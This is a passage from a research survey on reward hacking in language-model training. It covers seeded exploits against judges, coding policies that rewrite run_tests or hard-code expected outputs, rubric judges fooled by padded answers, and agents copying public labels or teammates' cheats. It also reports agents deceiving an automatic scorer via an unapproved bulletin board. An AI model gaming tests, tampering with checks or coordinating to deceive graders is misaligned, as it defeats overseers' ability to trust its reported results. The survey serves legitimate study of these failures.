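All these onsets followed deliberate seeding, except in the run whose judge was built to accept unboxed answers. None of the three main runs without seeded patterns had an onset. Neither did the run mentioned earlier with only five pattern answers in 76,800, which used the specially trained judge from Huang and colleagues' study. This is expected if onset depends on exposure, since a few rewards in 300 steps are far fewer than the hundreds that other runs needed. But it also means that Lyu and colleagues did not observe how these patterns arise naturally.

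Small amounts of seeding can occur by accident. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, strongly affected later reinforcement learning. The runs with two seeded patterns used two to three times that share. In the main runs, pattern strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, a much less realistic share.

Longer training can also make up for a low base rate. The policy of Huang and colleagues had no seeded exploits and began to exploit its judge after about 450 steps of 8,192 answers each, or 3.7 million answers. If it had produced exploit patterns at the same rate as the small unseeded policy, five per 76,800 answers, it would have produced about 240 by then. The judge would have accepted only some of these, so the number rewarded would be roughly of the same order as the 234 to 804 rewards in the main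 runs, but somewhat lower. Huang and colleagues also saw exploitation after about 400 steps on another mathematics dataset and about 200 on a science dataset.

Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi report ten runs that trained policies without seeding against a judge that gave yes/no verdicts. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which became fixed within about 170 steps.

Measuring exposure in advance has a similar limit. If a pattern does not appear in 4,000 sampled answers, its base rate is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, so its exposure could still be as high as 0.19. At that exposure, the pattern would earn at most about 60 rewards in a 300-step run, unless training made it more common. In a run ten times as long, it could earn several hundred.

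Lyu and colleagues trained only one small policy, so the numbers may differ for other models and tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built biases into judges that score answers by a rubric and tested eight combinations of bias and dataset. They saw onsets between steps 68 and 478 in six combinations and none in the other two, possibly because the rewarded behaviour was rare on those datasets. Deng and colleagues found that the base rate alone does not determine the onset in coding.

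A larger policy may also find exploits that nobody has listed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against reasoning judges on open-ended tasks learned to write answers that misled those judges. The same answers scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Measuring the exposure of such a strategy before training requires already knowing what to look for.

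## Training against unit tests and rubrics

A coding policy can raise its score by tampering with the tests, or by writing code that works only on the tests it can see. Deng and colleagues studied both loopholes with two Qwen3 models, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and nearly 1,000 programming problems. In most runs, the prompt named run_tests as the function that would evaluate the program, but did not show that function. A program earned full marks if it passed either the real tests or a run_tests function that the policy had written. In the other runs, the prompt contained a few example tests and passing those was enough for full marks, so a program could store the expected outputs.

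The study covers 325 runs, 33 training recipes and over 19.3 million answers. A recipe is the starting policy, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step where at least half of the sampled answers are exploits. Where the policy could write its own test function, they also count failed attempts, and correct programs that come with a test function weaker than the real one. A policy can therefore reach onset while many of its programs still work.

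The base rate alone did not determine when onset occurred. One starting policy exploited the loophole more often than another before training but took longer to reach onset. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times under different training recipes.

### Simulating a training run

Deng and colleagues therefore built SimHack, a simulator that forecasts onset from the whole recipe. It replaces the policy's parameters with three probabilities for each problem: that the next answer is correct, that it is an exploit, or that it is anything else. Each simulated step has four parts:

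1. SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules for that step.
2. It draws the prescribed number of answers to each problem at random, using the three probabilities.
3. It compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It adjusts the probabilities on every problem, including those outside the batch.

The adjustments scale with the learning rate and depend on numbers that SimHack fits to real runs. These numbers describe how strongly a rewarded answer to one problem affects the others and how strongly each problem responds, so a rewarded exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on all of them. Because the draws are random, 100 simulated runs give a range of possible onsets.

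In the main test, SimHack learned from ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe and then forecast eight recipes for the larger one. Its forecasts of median onset were off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 means exactly the right order. The error was zero for one recipe with a low learning rate, probably because its runs never reached onset, in which case the researchers record the last step. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

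For comparison, Deng and colleagues split ten real runs of each recipe in half and used one half to predict the other, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Because both halves come from the same ten runs, one half's median tends to be too low when the other's is too high. Even a perfect forecast of the overall median would miss each half's median by roughly 12%, so SimHack could hardly have done better on this test.

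The forecasts require detailed base rates, so before training, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each problem. That came to about a million answers, 17 times as many as an average run trains on. They had to do this only once per starting policy.

### More answers per problem, and a different order

Onset tended to come earlier when the policy wrote more answers to each problem, because a rare exploit was more likely to appear and earn a reward. But measuring onset in steps can be misleading, because each step also uses more feedback. With 16 problems per step, a step contains 256 answers at 16 per problem and 1,024 at 64 per problem. Sampling 64 answers per problem therefore uses less feedback than sampling 16 only if onset comes in less than a quarter as many steps.

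Training on easy problems before hard ones, a common choice, also led to earlier onset of exploits than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems at the end yield few correct answers to compete with exploits. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits took hold only on hard problems.

Deng and colleagues then designed new problem orders by hand and picked four that did well in simulation. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders: random, easy problems first, exploit-prone problems first and exploit-prone problems last. The policy therefore needed almost twice as much feedback to reach onset, with the same problems and grader. Before onset, the share of answers that were correct without exploiting was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The gain over a random order alone may be smaller, since some of the ordinary orders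 bring onset forward. The loophole also stayed open, so a longer run could still end in exploitation.

### Base rates and growth rates

These results seem to conflict with those of the judge study, though the two studies addressed different questions. In the judge study, exposure (the product of base rate, false-positive rate and answers per step) correctly predicted the first exploit in every main run where an exploit took hold.

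| | Lyu and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which exploit comes first? | When do exploits dominate? |
| Exploits in a run | 14 patterns, accepted at different rates | One loophole |
| Onset | A rise of 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row | Half of sampled answers |
| Training settings | The same in the main runs | Varied between recipes |

Patterns within one run share the same learning rate, problem order and group size, so these settings affect them all alike. Across recipes, differences in these settings can outweigh a difference in base rate. Suppose an exploit starts at 2% of answers in recipe A and its odds double every 20 steps, while in recipe B it starts at 0.1% and its odds double every 10 steps. Which recipe appears to exploit first depends on the threshold used to define onset. Recipe B reaches 50% first, after about 100 steps compared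 with 112 for A, but recipe A is the first to rise by five percentage points, after about 38 steps compared with 57 for B.

When the training recipe is held fixed, how often a policy uses an exploit before training predicts fairly well when it will learn the exploit. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a particular word, without telling it about this reward. The word was different in each run.

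| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The three lowest rates match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, so they are too uncertain to rank. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows the spread of an exploit but never prevents it, though the experiment does not test exploits much rarer than these. In one of Lyu and colleagues' unseeded runs, exploits made up about 0.007% of answers, and none took hold in 300 steps.

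Prime Intellect also kept the rewarded word the same ("silver") and changed how it scored the rest of the task. In one version, a text had to pass every visible check to earn any credit on the visible task, which almost never happened. Half the texts contained "silver" by step 38. When the model earned partial credit on seven checks and could steadily improve, it took until step 77 for half the texts to contain the word. If all the answers in a group earn the same score on the visible task, only the hidden word distinguishes them, so it determines the whole update.

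This also happened when the visible task was too easy. With only the easiest check active, every text passed from the start, and half contained "silver" by step 47. Easy problems did not lead to exploits in Lyu and colleagues' runs, probably because an exploit there earned no more than a correct answer. Prime Intellect added a reward for the word to the task score, so even a perfect text could gain by including it.

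An exploit must also work on many problems to spread quickly. In the runs with visible example tests, the programs that passed only the examples were at first mostly ordinary wrong solutions, and few clearly hard-coded the outputs. Hard-coding eventually dominated. A wrong algorithm usually helps on one problem, whereas storing the expected outputs can help on any of them. The patterns in Lyu and colleagues' study all worked across problems, so this difference did not arise there.

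Poor transfer between problems may explain why one attempt to produce exploitation failed. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit them very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When not asked to exploit, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B did so in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 32B in under 5%. When asked, both succeeded in about 35%. The Qwen model could therefore find new exploits but rarely tried to unless asked.

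### Where base rates come from

*Countdown-Code* shows that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can accidentally raise the base rate of exploits. In its task, a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model gets one file for its solution and another containing the test, and can edit both. It can therefore pass by replacing the test with one that always succeeds, or by changing the target.

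The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini could not find a correct expression, it sometimes tampered with the test, and about 190 of the kept solutions (about 1.2%) were exploits. Filtering could not remove them because it used the same flawed test.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to exploit the test during reinforcement learning. Several others learned to after fine-tuning, even though their exploit rates were still close to zero when reinforcement learning began. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters peaked at exploit rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero despite seeing the same examples, so a 1% share is enough for some models but not all.

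For small models, the proportion of exploits seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B exploited less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on 15,599 examples, about 190 of which were exploits. After training on 2,000 examples that included 100 exploits, it exploited about 80% of the time. The smaller set also gave the model less practice at solving the task honestly, so the comparison is not exact.

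The examples also affected which exploit the policy learned. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always disabled the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to exploit without the examples always changed the target.

### A judge for every criterion

Medical and scientific questions often have no unit tests. A rubric divides the quality of an answer into criteria, such as whether it mentions a particular side effect, and a language-model judge decides which ones the answer meets. If all the criteria are desirable, the reward is

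(total weight of the criteria judged to be met) / (total weight of all criteria)

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 questions with an average of 26 criteria each. If 26 criteria have equal weights, their total has 27 possible values and can carry up to 4.8 bits. The total also gives partial credit, which makes exploits easier to find because the policy can mislead the judge on one criterion at a time. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. If eight answers would tie but the judge wrongly credits one of them with an extra criterion, that answer therefore gets the same advantage as the only accepted answer in a group of eight graded by a yes/no judge.

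Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models to check the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. The error rates before training in the table use the three models' majority vote instead.

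| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong credits among all rulings before training, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrong credits among all rulings before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrong share of new credits, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of new credits that were wrong also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters. Part of the rise may occur because real improvements run out, so wrong credits make up more of the new ones. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge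 was still improving at the end.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Across all runs, 36% of wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers where the judge inferred something unstated, and 29% to answers that were only related to what the criterion required. The better judge reduced false-positive rates without eliminating any type of exploit.

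Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers became without it. This difference shrank while training was improving the policy, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it did not show when the panel's scores had peaked.

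### What the rubric leaves out

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. The three frontier models compared the policy before and after medical training against the strong judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

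The cause is probably what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether statements are true or unwanted content is absent made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the rubrics. The frontier models may also penalize length more than people do.

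### Biases with different onsets

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with biased rubric judges, one judge scored quality and another added 0.5 if the answer showed a chosen feature. Onset of the exploit required both a gap between the total reward and the quality score and a high share of top-scoring answers that showed the feature.

Onset may depend on whether a feature occurs in good answers. For each of the six runs that reached onset, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

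| Rewarded feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Special format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

Onset generally came later when the ratio was lower. The reward for quality also favors features that appear in good answers over those that appear in bad ones. Six runs are too few to rule out other causes, such as different base rates.

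After onset, how quickly a feature spread also depended on how easily the policy could produce it. The special format was the only exploit that did not spread quickly. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the starting model for this format, the model succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

### Graders that accept too much

Mahmoud et al. and Wang et al. measured true quality with language models, which make mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true score exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features of the situation, such as the user's role. The policy explains the decision by citing features. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, the program can work out which features determined each decision. The true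 score rewards citing those features and no others.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against several flawed graders. One checked only that the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when three would have been enough. The grader's average score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with exact scores instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

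After these runs, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the graders on prepared explanations. They measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations (s) and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. From the runs themselves, they took the share of training steps that produced any update (u). The resulting damage, meaning the loss in true score compared with exact grading, was roughly

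damage ≈ β × s × u

with β = 1.81 for graders that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. Lenient graders thus did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. A lenient grader can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to adopt, whereas a strict one mostly wastes feedback by failing to reward good answers.

The difference is better established than its size. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 7.3. When the researchers repeated the experiments with different software, lenient graders again did more damage, but the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The grader that ignored padding lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original experiments and by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the repeats.

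Arunkumar and colleagues cite another experiment on GSM8K in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. This need not be a contradiction, because a grader that accepts wrong answers at random does not reward any one exploit more than another.

The factor u explains why a very poor grader can do limited damage. One grader checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. It ranked explanations no better than chance, but it soon gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of 150 steps produced no update and the policy could not learn an exploit from them. The true score still fell slightly, to 0.714.

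### How large the learned change must be

In the range they tested, Arunkumar and colleagues found no sign that limiting the number of trainable parameters prevents exploits. The grader that ignored padding reduced the true score by 0.084 points when training adjusted 1.3 million parameters and by 0.083 points when it adjusted 7.3 million.

Morris and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% with a much smaller change, training only 13 numbers that take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Their method combines the model's existing weights with fixed random matrices, and the 13 numbers only set how strongly each matrix contributes. Almost all of the trained policy's mathematical knowledge was therefore already in the original model.

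Fine-tuning on worked solutions, again with 13 numbers, reached only 83% accuracy. Worked solutions contain many details of wording that don't affect accuracy, and the training data doesn't distinguish them from the details that do. Rewards carry far fewer bits, but those bits indicate whether an attempt succeeded.

The 15-point gain probably overstates how much training the 13 numbers improved the model's reasoning. In a separate experiment with different training problems and a different test procedure, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. Some of the 15-point gain may come from learning how to present answers. On the harder MATH500 problems, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.6%.

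An update of this size could probably also teach a policy a simple exploit, but Morris and colleagues did not test this, because their grader checked for exact matches with the right answer.

A small update does limit overfitting, because the 13 numbers can be set in at most 2²⁰⁸ ways, however much feedback the policy received. With 7,500 training problems, the counting argument from the leaderboard case limits the gap between average scores on training problems and new ones to about 10 points, with 95% confidence. Counting replies instead would give no useful limit, since training used about 90,000 of them.

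Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a version that also allows for randomness in the policy's answers. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the update compresses to C bits, and the policy writes n answers to each of m training problems for the evaluation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected score on new problems is at least the average training score minus

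(1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

With 208 bits, 7,500 problems, 16 answers per problem and a 5% risk, this margin is about 13 points.

To keep updates small without losing much accuracy, Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with many adjustable parameters. They then trained a student with very few adjustable parameters to imitate the teacher, and rounded the values of those parameters. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student's guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of its measured accuracy, but the guarantee does not cover the teacher.

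What the theorem guarantees depends on which grader supplies the scores. If a policy passes by writing its own run_tests function and the scores come from the flawed grader used in training, the theorem guarantees that the exploit will keep working on new problems. If a reliable grader scores the same answers instead, the theorem gives a lower limit on true performance, however the policy was trained.

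## Coding agents that learn the exploit outside the grader's replies

The number of replies a grader gives limits what a policy can learn about the grader only if the policy has no other source of information. Coding agents often have other sources. Their working folder may contain the tests or the correct labels, their training data contains many programming tricks, and they may see what other agents have submitted. In Gallego's GPU tasks, disclosing the settings led GPT-5.5 to write special cases. When Bertran and colleagues told research agents to care only about the score, the agents used validation labels for training, though more ordinary requests can have the same effect.

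### Labels in the workspace

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a common way of working with coding agents, in which the user watches a reported score and keeps asking for a higher one. They first had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write scripts that predict a yes/no label from census data. The agents could see 600 training examples and 200 public test examples, all labeled, but not another 200 private examples. After each round, the user reported the accuracy on the public examples and asked for an improvement.

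Public accuracy reached 100% in all ten runs, five per model, while private accuracy averaged about 81%. The agents used the public labels as a shortcut in every run. GPT-5.4 first did so in round 1.4 on average, and Opus in round 3.6. Given its average of 1.4, GPT-5.4 must have exploited the labels in round one in at least three of its five runs, before it had received any score.

The scores could not have supplied the labels, which were all in the label file from the start. If a script is right 81% of the time and its errors are unpredictable, correcting them takes about 140 more bits (200 × H(0.81)). A score on 200 examples has 201 possible values, so the nine scores returned before the tenth and final round carry at most 69 bits.

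The transcript bound fails for the same reason. Only one transcript is possible before the first reply, so with 200 examples the public score should exceed the true accuracy by at most 8.7 points, with 95% confidence. But when a script copies the public labels and predicts the others normally, its public score exceeds its true accuracy by about 19 points.

For their main benchmark, AgentPressureBench, Chen and colleagues turned 34 Kaggle competitions into small code repositories with the public labels inside. Thirteen models attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per run. Of the 1,326 runs, 403 (30%) exploited the labels at least once, including runs on every task. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, but its rates for the individual model families match 403. GPT models exploited the labels in 61.0% of runs and Claude models in 27.3%, while Llama and DeepSeek models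 rarely did. The true rates may be slightly higher, because when 214 rounds were checked against human judgements, the model that classified them had missed 15 exploits and wrongly flagged two.

In the runs with an exploit, the first exploit appeared in round 10.2 on average for GPT models (median 7) and round 12.0 for Claude models (median 10). The labels were in the folder from the start, so the models did not spend the earlier rounds searching for a hidden exploit. GPT models mostly copied the labels into their answers, while Claude models mostly trained on them.

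Models that did better on the private examples also tended to exploit more. The rank correlation between the two peaked at 0.77 after five rounds and was 0.72 after all 30. The sample had only 13 models from four families, so the correlation could partly reflect differences in how developers train their models. Exploitation also affects the private scores used to measure ability. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97.1% of its runs but ranked only slightly above the middle on private scores. Many GPT runs stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score, so they had little chance to make real improvements.

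### Pressure and wording

Chen and colleagues then varied the user's messages. In each setting, four models attempted three tasks once each, for a total of 12 runs. With mild messages such as "Nice improvement", the first exploit came in round 19.67 on average. With messages such as "This still is not enough!!!", it came in round 4.08. Harsher messages did not always bring earlier exploits, since with abusive messages containing swear words the average was round 12.17. The user reported the same kind of score in every setting, so the messages changed how the agents used the labels rather than what they could learn about them.

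Instructions had an even larger effect. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the labels. A reminder that the labels belonged to a held-out test set reduced this to nine of 12, and a ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one of 12. The sample is small, so one in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%.

The agents' reasoning in two of these runs shows that they had already noticed the shortcut. Under the ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the answers, reread the instruction and dropped the idea. Under the milder reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels but then copied them straight into its submission.

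### Tests that an agent can read

Visible tests give an agent a similar opportunity. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task description, for example by expecting 3 where the correct answer is 2. They told agents to follow the description when the two conflict. A correct program cannot pass, so every pass is an exploit.

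Zhong and colleagues tested models on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The models exploited the tests 33% of the time on average when they had one submission, and 38% of the time when they had up to ten and learned which tests had failed. Most of the exploitation therefore happened without a reply to any earlier submission. If each submission had independently had a 33% chance of exploiting the tests, ten submissions would have raised the rate to 98%. Instead, a model that did not exploit a task at first usually never did. Zhong and colleagues suggest that failed honest attempts make models more inclined to cheat, which could explain the small rise.

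Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also made the models less successful on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved success on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognised particular test inputs.

Code can also fit visible tests too closely without deliberate cheating. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) studied 449 bug reports with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each report, one system wrote a repair and another used the same model to write a test. The researchers then checked the repairs against hidden tests from the projects' developers.

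With Claude, 229 repairs passed the generated test on the first attempt, before any revision against it, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. Claude wrote both the repairs and the generated tests, so it may have misread some reports the same way both times.

For the other 220 reports, the model saw the generated test and the error logs and could revise its work up to 15 times. This produced 22 more passes, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 25.5%. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 33.0% to 35.9%.

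In one case, the web framework Django displayed stored data with single quotes instead of the double quotes that JSON requires. The generated test checked only one simple value, and the revised code passed it. But the code showed an empty placeholder for values that JSON cannot represent, where the hidden test required the original value.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried giving the model less information during revision. The table covers only repairs that passed the generated test after revision.

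| Information during revision | Claude: passed | Claude: failed hidden tests | GPT-4o: passed | GPT-4o: failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and diagnostic hints | 22 | 14 | 22 | 13 |
| Diagnostic hints only | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

Fifteen pass/fail replies carry at most 15 bits, yet more than half of the repairs that passed after this feedback failed the hidden tests. The revisions may not have caused all these failures, because the 220 reports were the ones where the first repair had failed its test, so they were probably harder than average. The samples are also too small to rank the three settings.

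Showing the model the developers' own tests helped more, but 13 of the 223 Claude repairs that passed these tests (5.8%) still broke something that had worked before.

### Learning from a teammate

An agent can also learn an exploit from another agent. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using problems from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test expects a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special cases for test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could read and run the tests before submitting. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

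Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 among agents working alone when they received this sentence, and fell to 4 of 68 among team agents when they didn't. Agents given the sentence knew the grader's rule for accepting code before they had submitted anything.

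In later rounds, the record showed each teammate's previous code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. Some agents also saw more than one cheat. Another experiment avoided both difficulties by fixing the number of accepted cheats in the record.

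| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single observation was therefore enough to pass on the exploit in most cases. The policies of Lyu and colleagues needed between 234 and 804 rewards before they learned an exploit. Those rewards had to change the policy's parameters, whereas Vaid's agents only had new text in their context. The effect also depended on keeping that text in context. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%.

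A shared record also shortens the search for the first exploit. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating unprompted on each attempt, a single agent takes about 14 attempts on average to cheat for the first time. In a team of 16, at least one agent cheats in the first round 69% of the time, if their choices are independent. The others can copy the cheat in the next round.

An "accepted" label carries at most one bit, but the code beside it shows a method that works. Vaid tested the label's effect separately by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record added that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated anyway. Rejecting an exploit denies its submitter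 the reward, but other agents can still learn from the submission if it stays visible.

The exploit also spread without any labels. Vaid planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

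Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in these tests. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This may not hold for other Claude models or settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied exploits from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

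Agents have also looked for exploits together outside such experiments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026. They were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

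### How often current models cheat

Cheating rates from late 2026 differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table takes the GPT and Gemini 4 figures from the tracker and the others from Faisal.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
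|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this ranking mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Other tests give different rates because they use different tasks and definitions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counted as cheating any forbidden or out-of-scope action that served as a shortcut, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

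In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had people review 456 agent runs and found at least one exploit in 69% of them. That figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in general, because the 456 runs were selected from more than 31,000 and include exploits that people had deliberately elicited. The exploits typically came partway through a run, after some legitimate work. The agents may have needed time to find an exploit, or they may have turned to one they already knew about when honest work stalled.

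A cheating rate depends on both the chance that an agent knows a workable exploit and the chance that it uses one it knows. A low rate can therefore come from a reluctance to cheat, even if the exploit is easy to find. In Vaid's experiment, Opus 5.5 had a working exploit available and did not use it. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 exploited the tests 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one, though the tasks were the same and the exploits were no harder to find.

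The effect of instructions also varies between models. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest of three prompts reduced the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with stricter instructions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) makes agents' inclination to cheat easier to measure by adding known shortcuts to 89 tasks, so researchers can check whether agents still take them when told not to.

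A model's inclination to cheat can also change with the difficulty of the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman interprets this as evidence that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still achieve an honest solution.

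The number of queries a policy needs to come across an exploit therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the exploit. If we treat GPT-5's two rates as base rates, the first exploit takes an average of 1.1 attempts under the loose prompt and 100 under the strict one. A base rate measured under one prompt may greatly underestimate the rate under another, and even a strict prompt may not keep the rate low on problems the policy cannot solve honestly.

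## What accepted answers cannot tell the trainer

A trainer who sees a policy's scores rise cannot tell from the scores alone whether the policy is getting better at the task or at exploiting the grader. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of the training run doesn't help either, unless the trainer has information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts.

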